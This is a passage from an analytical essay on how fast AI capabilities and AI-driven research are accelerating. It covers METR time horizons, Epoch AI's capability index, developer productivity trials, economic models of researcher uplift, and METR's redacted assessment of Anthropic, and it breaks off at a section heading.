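All these sums assume that every doubling takes equally long. Todd reports a common view that later ones should be easier, because an agent that has learned to plan and correct its errors over several weeks should manage several months too. If each doubling takes a fixed fraction r of the time that the previous one took, and the first takes d months, then n doublings take:

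T = d × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

The table applies this to a working month and to a working year of 2,000 hours, which is 7.1 doublings away. Each cell gives the number of months needed if the first doubling takes four months, followed by the number if it takes seven.

| Each doubling takes | Working month | Working year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% longer than the last | 16 or 28 | 39 or 68 |
| The same time | 14 or 25 | 28 or 50 |
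| 10% less | 12 or 22 | 21 or 37 |
| 20% less | 11 or 19 | 16 or 28 |

The assumption shifts the date on which agents reach a horizon of one working month by a few months. For a working year, it matters as much as the choice between the two doubling times. If r is below one, infinitely many doublings fit into d/(1 − r) months. With a first doubling of four months and each later one 20% shorter than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 20 months, in October 2027. An infinite horizon would mean that length alone no longer made a task harder for the agent.

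A commenter on Todd's article objects that people don't develop this way, since a junior programmer who does well on tasks of several weeks may still not be ready to plan and guide a project of a million lines of code. Nguyen and Fithian's results give the objection some support, since above 30 minutes each doubling of task length adds about the same amount of difficulty. But they have no data on tasks of several months, where Todd's argument would have to apply.

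Forecasters close to the data have also underestimated the pace of progress. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, published predictions for 2026 on 14 January. Within weeks she thought her software engineering predictions were much too conservative, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, published on Planned Obsolescence.

### A broader index and a test for acceleration

Epoch AI combines results from 37 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so the index doesn't depend on a single set of tasks. It uses the statistical approach that Ho and colleagues developed for their common scale. The approach estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so models can be compared even if they took different tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. These scores show that one model is ahead of another, but they don't translate into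 human terms, such as what either model can do in a day.

The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to a September 2026 Epoch AI data insight. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, above the earlier trend, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The team fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each record and compared their predictions with the data that followed, mainly over the next six months. They then added one more data point and repeated the test. Checking predictions against later data guards against choosing a curve just because it is flexible enough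 to fit past data.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. A pair of straight lines described them best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. This one-time change of pace is much less dramatic than continuing acceleration, but several curves that keep accelerating predicted almost as well, and Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate.

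WeirdML was the only measure for which a single straight line fit best. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent training has not targeted this setting. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change. Progress did speed up on the other three measures, but they focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. Epoch AI warns that other abilities may not have accelerated as much.

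### From benchmark to real work

METR's tasks are cleaner than most jobs because the instructions contain everything the agent needs and the criteria for success are explicit. The people who set the times were also new to each problem, so METR advises treating a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer. An employee who knows the project might need much less time. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and their scores drop substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

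METR found similar exponential growth in other domains, but with horizons of very different lengths, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If horizons double every four months, a field whose horizon is a hundred times shorter than another's is 6.6 doublings behind it, or a little over two years.

Some of the skills where models are furthest behind matter a great deal for research. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving at such work. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, while the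 models of a year earlier were clearly below it.

Companies have begun to publish results from their own work, which are better evidence than any benchmark of whether AI can take over research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers tasks that its employees gave to agents. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at about 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models), a difference that an average horizon hides.

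In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares such data with the horizons that the benchmark trend implies. At 80% success, the implied horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. He argues that the gap is growing and that forecasters should rely on the company data. However, he infers his benchmark figures from ECI scores rather than taking them from METR's measurements, and they reach well beyond the range where METR considers its task set reliable.

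The 80% threshold also makes the comparison very sensitive to bad tasks, as Naam's critics have pointed out. Suppose that 15% of the tasks employees delegate are impossible. An agent must then succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On a curve as shallow as Opus 4.6's, this shortens the 80% horizon from an hour to about four minutes, but the 50% horizon only from 14 hours to 7. The 15% is hypothetical, but a modest share of impossible tasks could explain much of a 33-fold gap. It would not explain why success differs so much between kinds of task, or why people with no stake in the chart reach similar conclusions about real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that top Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

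Long projects also require consistency on easy steps. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right every time across repeats and variants.

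Most of that drop comes from compounding errors. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right 88.5% of the time. Its chance of completing a task with a hundred such steps is below 5% unless it corrects its mistakes. Agents that finish tasks that take many hours must therefore be catching many of their own errors.

The exam also doesn't show that people are more consistent than models. *Humanity's First Exam* reports a trial in which four people answered one question from each group, typically in about a minute, and were right 90.8% of the time. That is lower than the best models' score on a single try, and nobody tested whether the same person would be right repeatedly. Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the models' wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text. These errors matter more for AGI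 than for an automated coder, which works mainly with text.

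## How much AI speeds up individual researchers

An agent that can finish a day-long task may save its user less than a day, because the user has to describe the task, wait for the result, check it and sometimes redo it. Uplift is the factor by which AI raises a person's output once that time is counted, so a researcher with an uplift of 2 gets twice as much done as they would without AI.

AI research consists roughly of writing code, running experiments, and deciding which experiments to run and what their results mean. AI now writes a large part of the code and runs a growing share of the experiments, but it does much less of the deciding.

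### Coding and experiments

Claude wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026. Before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic reports that many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. The company also tested its automated code reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of the claude.ai website. People still review code too, and their reviews have become a bottleneck.

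Agents run experiments well when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the program faster without failing any correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. These speedups depend on how much the original program could be improved, so they don't carry over to real training runs, but the comparison between models and people is fair.

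In a more open-ended project, agents looked for ways to let a weak AI model supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did only as well as the weak one, and 100% meant it did as well as when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

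None of this gives an uplift. To estimate that, someone has to compare similar work done with and without AI.

### The trial that found a slowdown

METR ran such a comparison between February and June 2025 and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and paid them $150 an hour. The developers worked on 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, in projects they had contributed to for five years on average. They listed the tasks and forecast how long each would take, and then a simulated coin toss for each task allowed AI on 136 and ruled it out on 110. Most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

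Defining the tasks beforehand matters because AI can raise other measures of output without anyone getting more done. For example, it may write longer code for the same purpose or lead people to split one change into several.

| Source of the estimate | Change in completion time with AI |
|---|---|
| 34 economists, forecasting | 39% less |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecasting | 38% less |
| The developers, before the tasks | 24% less |
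| The developers, after the study | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more (range 2% to 39% more) |

Screen recordings show that, with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The slowdown was greater on tasks they knew well. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had unwritten conventions that the AI had no information about.

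Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to new projects, unfamiliar code or later models. It is now out of date as a measure of AI, but the gap between what the developers believed and what was measured remains more relevant. The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take long, yet they were wrong about whether AI helped. They thought they had worked 1.25 times as fast with AI (1/0.80), but they had actually worked 0.84 times as fast (1/1.19). They overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5.

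### Why the method stopped working

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. METR (2026) reported these figures in February 2026 but warned that they were unreliable and probably understated the time saved.

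The main problem was that people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, though a pay cut to $50 an hour probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

Another developer admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Suppose someone has one such task and nine ordinary ones, each of which takes two hours without AI and 10% less with it. AI would cut the total from 38 hours to 18.2, more than doubling their speed. If they withhold the long task from the trial, it will find a saving of only 10%. METR thinks the bias is limited because only a minority of tasks and developers dropped out, but a few tasks can account for most of the time saved.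 However, if a developer would never have spent 20 hours on the long task, AI did not save them 18 hours.

Parallel agents caused a different problem, because a developer might start an agent on one task and work on another while waiting. If both tasks run during the same hour and the developer records an hour for each, the total is two hours, the same as if they had done the tasks one after the other at an hour each, so the record misses the doubling in output per hour.

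Reanalysis can't recover the tasks that developers chose not to submit. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* finds speed-ups between 5% and 25%, depending on the tasks and developers. METR has considered shorter trials with higher pay, and trials that assign each person to work entirely with or entirely without AI. The second design would prevent people from choosing which tasks to submit, but would probably discourage even more of the keenest AI users from taking part.

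### From lines of code to research output

Using company records avoids having to recruit people to work without AI, but it is hard to estimate from them how much AI speeds up research. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In July, Thomas Kwa of METR estimated what this might mean for research. He presented his conclusion as his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagree with it.

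Kwa starts with a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard way for economists to relate output to two inputs:

Y = C^β × N^(1−β)

In Kwa's model, research output depends on the amount of code and the amount of all other work. The exponent on code is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, which Kwa sets at one half. If code grows eightfold and other work stays the same, research output grows by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

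A more familiar calculation gives a lower speedup. If a researcher spends half of a project's time on coding, and AI makes only the coding eight times as fast, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5/8, or about 56%, of its former time. The researcher therefore works about 1.8 times as fast.

The two calculations start from different facts. In the second, every project needs a fixed amount of code, so a researcher who finishes 1.8 times as many projects writes only 1.8 times as much code. No speed-up in coding could raise that to the eightfold growth Anthropic reported, so its engineers must be putting more code into each project, perhaps by testing several designs instead of debating which one to build. Under Cobb-Douglas, the extra code adds value, but each additional line adds less than the one before.

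To see how much depends on this, Kwa also uses a more general function, with constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

Y = [β × C^ρ + (1 − β) × N^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity σ measures how easily code can replace other work. At zero the two are like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without the other. At one the function becomes Cobb-Douglas. At high values code and other work are like butter and margarine. If AI makes each hour of coding g times as productive, and researchers divide their time in the best way, the uplift U and the growth in code M are:

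U = [β × g^(σ−1) + 1 − β]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

With σ at zero and g at 8, the first equation gives the 1.8 from the fixed-project calculation. Kwa instead holds M at 8, as Anthropic reported, and solves for the rest:

| Elasticity σ | Coding speed-up per hour (g) | Time spent coding | Uplift (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
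| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes with how well code substitutes for other work. If code is a poor substitute, only an enormous speed-up in coding could explain how much code researchers produced, and that speed-up leaves them most of the day for other work. If code is a good substitute, a modest speed-up is enough to explain the output, because researchers spend nearly all their time coding.

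The result is much more sensitive to β, which Kwa chose after asking people what seemed reasonable. Under Cobb-Douglas, an eightfold increase in code gives an uplift of 1.9 if coding took 30% of researchers' time and 4.3 if it took 70%. Kwa also tried a model in which AI speeds up routine code much more than code where mistakes have serious consequences. This lowered the uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7.

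The biggest doubt is whether a line of code is worth as much as it was in 2024. In METR's first trial, developers with AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold growth in lines of code by a middle value of 1.83 gives 4.4, which implies an uplift of around 2. Kwa doubts that longer code explains much of the recent growth, because Claude was already writing most of the code in late 2025, when output was only 2.5 times the old level.

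Some of the new code may also be barely useful. Kwa has seen colleagues at METR redo a project's whole statistical method for a single sanity check, which nobody would have done by hand. People may also write more code than their research needs because coding with AI is fun. Nate Rush, who co-led the 2025 trial, guessed that the real increase in code might be closer to 2.5-fold, which would give an uplift of about 1.6.

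Kwa considered 2.5 a reasonable central estimate, which leaves out any help AI gives with work other than coding. If AI also made that work 1.3 times as productive, the Cobb-Douglas figure would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. An uplift of about 2 for Anthropic's researchers in mid-2026 seems easy to defend, but a figure much above 3 needs evidence from outside the codebase.

### What the later company figures can show

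Anthropic has since disclosed much larger numbers in filings for its stock market listing. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026) reports that Claude wrote over 90% of contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026, and that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

A share of 90% is compatible with almost any uplift. Engineers may be writing a tenth as much code as before, with no increase in the total, or they may be writing as much as before while Claude adds nine times that amount. The 45-fold growth rules out the first case, but it suggests that 90% understates Claude's share. If people wrote the remaining 10%, each would be writing 4.5 times as much code by hand as in 2024. Anthropic had explained in June that the code it can't attribute to Claude includes automatically generated files, and that its tracking has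 gaps.

For 45-fold growth in code, Kwa's Cobb-Douglas formula gives an uplift of 6.7. But his original estimate was stable only because growth in code happened to be near e², or 7.4, where σ has almost no effect. At eightfold growth, the results for σ = 0.5 and σ = 2 differed by only 6%. At 45-fold growth, the same equations give 3.7 and 12.2. The amount of code has therefore become a worse guide to research output as it has grown. Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing how its researchers divide their time.

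Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from below 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). This is better evidence of automation than a count of lines of code because it concerns who directs the work. However, Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, and they may share the blind spots of the model whose work they rate. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to let outside evaluators monitor such figures.

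The 26% also doesn't translate into an uplift without further assumptions. If the total amount of work were fixed and Claude's part took no human time, people would have 74% of the work left and could finish it 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). If Claude leads projects that nobody would otherwise have started, the gain depends on what those projects are worth.

Staff estimates cover all of a researcher's work, including work that doesn't show up in code. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a real fourfold gain would be grounds for much shorter timelines, and that better measurement would be hard but feasible.

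If Anthropic's staff overestimated their speed by the same factor of 1.5 as the developers in METR's first trial, the fourfold gain would shrink to 2.7, close to Kwa's estimate. This agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, because most of those developers were new to their tools, while people at Anthropic use Claude all day and may also be inclined to think well of it. Even a correct figure for individuals wouldn't show how fast the company progresses, which also depends on computing power. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year ago (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

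### Does AI have research taste?

Anthropic tested Claude's judgement on real research sessions from early 2026. The company picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whose step was better. It judged Claude Opus 4.5's step better than the researcher's 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's step better 64% of the time.

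The researcher had chosen badly at these moments. At 127 others, where the researcher's move was strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time. If both rates hold generally, a model would make the better choice more than half the time only if researchers chose badly at over two-thirds of such moments (0.64 × 0.68 + 0.20 × 0.32 = 0.5). Claude could be a useful adviser to a researcher who is stuck but would be a poor replacement for one who is doing well. METR's finding that Mythos 5 chose poor measures of success in an open-ended task is consistent with this.

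On 16 October 2026, an internal Claude model found, with no human input, the core of an algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This seems at first to be decisive evidence that AI speeds up researchers. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions, each involving three yes-or-no variables, can all hold at once. With n variables there are 2ⁿ combinations to try, and the hypothesis held that any method's running time must grow at least as fast as 2^(cn) for some constant c above zero. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n.

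The model produced 14 million tokens during its search. At Aschenbrenner's rate of roughly 100 tokens per minute of human thought, that equals more than a working year. The model had to judge which approaches were promising and when to give one up, because nobody gets through a search that long by trying things at random. In mathematics, this judgment is a large part of what people mean by taste.

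But theorists had already stated the question exactly and agreed that it mattered, so the model didn't need to work out what was worth asking. It could also test each step by logic, and a finished proof is either right or wrong. Anthropic had the proof checked in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step, but posted the paper with a note that people understood only some parts of it.

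Experiments in AI research rarely have such a check. A new training method may help a small model and do nothing for a large one, or raise a benchmark score for reasons unrelated to ability. Someone has to decide what the result means and whether it justifies a larger test. The 3-SAT result is therefore strong evidence that AI can do original work on a well-specified problem with a checkable answer, but much weaker evidence that it can run a research programme.

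Anthropic argues that research taste may matter less than researchers tend to think, because ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. The argument is most convincing for small experiments, where an agent can try a hundred mostly bad ideas with little compute and keep the good one. It is weaker for large training runs, which can occupy thousands of chips for months, because a company can't afford to run a hundred of them.

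## Whether a whole laboratory is moving faster

A company's acceleration is the factor by which its overall pace of progress exceeds an earlier pace. It can't be calculated from researchers' uplift alone, even when that uplift is well measured. It has to be measured separately, and the records needed to do so are mostly secret.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

In autumn 2026 Anthropic opened many of those records to METR, which published its findings on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people to the project from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI usage. They saw scores for unreleased models but did not try the models, and Anthropic could decline individual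 requests.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

Chan and Huamani report that Anthropic had invited METR while preparing to sell shares to the public. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. These are ordinary risks when an inspection depends on the company's goodwill, but the redactions are a bigger problem.

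Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

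Publishing all the evidence might not have settled the matter. METR says that much of the unpublished evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret it.

### A steeper line on the index

The main evidence that METR could publish is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. Todd could not get a clear account of how the two indexes differ. His best guess is that Anthropic's contains more coding and agentic tasks, while mathematics has more influence on the top end of Epoch AI's. METR compared the slope of the scores before and after October 2025.

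| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 |
| 95% interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times its earlier rate. The 95% interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it covers only errors in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include.

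METR got the range from 1.1 to 2.9 by varying its assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks. An index like this has no natural unit. Suppose scores rose by 10 points in the year before October 2025 and by 19 in the year after. If a point at the top of the scale represents only 60% as much real improvement as a point lower down, those 19 points count as only 11.4, and the acceleration drops from 1.9 to about 1.1. Most of the alternatives METR tried fitted the data about equally well, so the data don't determine which version of the scale is right. Anthropic's models are also close to the maximum score on more and more of the benchmarks, which leaves fewer tests that can measure the newest models.

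METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would account for some of the apparent speed-up. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make the pooled comparison a poorer guide to Anthropic's own progress. METR also warns that Anthropic's progress was fairly slow for a period before late 2025, which makes its later progress look faster by comparison.

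### One jump or a new trend

A single year of faster growth can come from a one-off jump or from a lasting change of pace. In the example above, a one-off jump of 9 points on top of the old trend gives 19 points in the first year and 10 in the second, while a lasting change gives 19 points in both years. The first year looks the same either way, but after two years the totals are 29 and 38 points, and the gap keeps growing.

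Anthropic's public models fit the first story reasonably well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that these models alone could suggest one step up at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.) He was always sceptical of that reading, and thinks the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule it out. METR dated those models by the day most employees could use them. Including the latest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7, which Anthropic had reported in its documentation for a recent Haiku model, to about 1.9.

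METR takes the milder view that the newer unreleased models make a lasting change more plausible than a single jump. That seems about right, since another year of data would distinguish between the two possibilities far better than a few extra models can.

The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Mowshowitz had not expected their surprise, because Anthropic had put the factor at 1.5 or more about six weeks earlier, when it released Claude Opus 5.5.

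### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, "perhaps about 80 percent" in Bot Mutiny's wording. In the published part of its reasoning, METR mainly rules out other explanations. It is confident that Anthropic's training compute did not grow faster than before, so more chips can't explain the change. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, when the pace first picked up, but that by October 2026 AI was the main reason the pace stayed high.

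*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) suggests that reinforcement learning may have contributed to the speed-up by making progress easier for a while without anyone working harder. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest cause. A different researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more of them. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up was due to AI.

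These observations don't yield the 80% figure on their own, and the argument connecting them to it is redacted. Readers can check that AI is a plausible cause, but they have to trust METR's estimate of its share. METR calls that estimate subjective and substantially uncertain.

Taken at face value, the figure lowers the acceleration due to AI. If overall progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI supplies 80% of the extra 0.9, then AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. (This assumes that the causes simply add up.)

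METR also looked for bottlenecks and found no obvious one that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The details are again redacted. For now, AI mainly helps people do research. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, although researchers described "signs of life".

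### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

The day after the assessment was published, METR's Ajeya Cotra argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger uplift for the people doing the research. She had taken no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence. Her argument has three steps.

She starts from effective compute, whose growth in orders of magnitude is the sum of growth in training compute and in algorithmic efficiency. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, better algorithms have to supply all of the extra progress. For overall progress to double, algorithms must improve faster than before by a factor of:

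x = 2 + (growth in compute) / (growth in algorithms)

The formula uses the old growth rates for both compute and algorithms. With Aschenbrenner's rates, half an order of magnitude a year from each, x is 3. If algorithms had been contributing twice as much as compute, x would be 2.5. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it are uncertain. Using the 1.7 worked out above instead of a full doubling gives 2.1 to 2.4, within her wider range. This calculation assumes that AECI rises in proportion to the orders of magnitude of effective compute. The equation that Ho and colleagues fitted to a similar index supports this assumption, but the uncertainty about the scale affects everything that follows.

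Her second step concerns experiments. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so labour is only one of two inputs to better algorithms. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas function in which labour and experiment compute matter equally:

algorithmic progress = labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

If experiment compute stays on its previous trend, making algorithmic progress x times as fast takes x² times as much labour. Making it 2 to 3 times as fast therefore takes 4 to 9 times as much.

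The third step allows for ideas getting harder to find. A company that improves its algorithms faster also uses up the easy improvements faster, and each new one takes more work. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and computing power made up for this. The human workforce is still growing at roughly its old rate, so the uplift from AI has to keep rising to hold progress at the new speed. Cotra thinks the necessary uplift may be about 10 after several months of fast progress. Going from 4 or 9 to 10 means the same pace takes between 1.1 and 2.5 times as much labour as it did at the start. She calls the result very uncertain.

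Cotra's tenfold uplift would let every researcher do ten days of thinking, reading and talking each day. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, because large teams spend so much of their time coordinating. Redwood Research had earlier defined a fourfold uplift similarly, as AI help worth as much to a company as having its technical staff work four hours for every hour that passes, without tiring.

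The equal weights in the second step do much of the work. If labour has weight w and experiment compute has weight 1 − w, the uplift needed is x^(1/w):

| Weight on labour | Uplift if algorithms improve 2× as fast | Uplift if algorithms improve 3× as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 39 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 9 |
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 4.8 |

So before allowing for ideas getting harder to find, the same observation about overall progress fits an uplift of less than 3 or of nearly 40. With equal weights, a company with twice the experiment compute predicted by the old trend would need only half the uplift for the same progress, and METR did not verify how Anthropic allocates its compute.

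Under Cobb-Douglas, enough labour can also always make up for a shortage of chips. The more general function that Kwa used for code and other work allows less substitution. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, even infinite labour could only double algorithmic progress, so Cotra's 2.5 to 3 would be impossible. Davidson reads METR's finding as evidence against such strong bottlenecks, since labour has sped up without a matching rise in the growth of compute, but he thinks a compute bottleneck could still appear later. His inference is sound if AI labour caused most of the speed-up, but outsiders can't check that part of METR's case.

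Cotra notes that her figure of 10 is close to the 12-fold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls in October. Staff answered the polls with emoji reactions on Slack, and METR treated the results as very loose evidence.

As another check, the calculation can be run backwards from Kwa's central estimate of Anthropic's uplift in mid-2026, which was about 2.5. With equal weights and the third step ignored, that uplift makes algorithms improve about 1.6 times as fast and overall progress 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. That overall figure is within the range that would not have surprised METR, and it matches METR's figure with all developers included. Either the uplift grew a great deal between the summer and October, or Kwa's method missed much of it, or the true acceleration is nearer 1.4 than 2. The public evidence isn't enough to tell which.

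### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described its own position differently a few weeks earlier. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, lists two findings on automated research: there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration", and AI is automating some components of the work while people remain involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) adds that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

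On 29 November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a more dramatic account. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he said a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. The article also links this to a faster release schedule.

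Both accounts can be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, a laboratory may need more and more help from AI just to keep its old pace, so AI could be a major cause of progress without any acceleration. A company can also release models more often without progressing faster, by dividing the same yearly improvement among more of them. The situation may also have changed between October and late November.

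The October finding is stronger evidence because it rests on an index tracked over time, while the other account rests on a remark in an interview. But "no significant acceleration" still allows for some acceleration. By Cotra's formula with equal weights, an uplift of 2 for every researcher at Google would raise overall progress by only about 20% to 30%. An increase that small could easily go unnoticed, since reasonable choices of method move METR's estimate for Anthropic between 1.1 and 2.9.

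The two companies may also simply differ. Nothing in METR's report shows that the field as a whole has doubled its pace.

### Tasks with clear answers

METR's conclusion covers well-specified tasks, where answers can be checked by a computer or against a marking scheme. Other abilities may not have sped up as much, and the same caveat applies to the measures that Epoch AI tested for acceleration. METR says the link between its figures and wider real-world ability is uncertain.

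Agents did much less well on a test of open-ended research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report early results from Epoch AI's InnovationEval, in which agents try to discover a new training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The published technique, described in a paper the agents had never seen, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The best attempts by recent frontier models achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

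The result covers one technique and an early version of the test, and 15% of a published advance is still some progress. The test also doesn't measure acceleration. A laboratory can double its pace with AI that invents nothing if people have the ideas and AI makes them easier to try, as the researcher who used to skip experiments described. The low score is a better argument against imminent full automation than against METR's figure.

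### Anthropic's threshold

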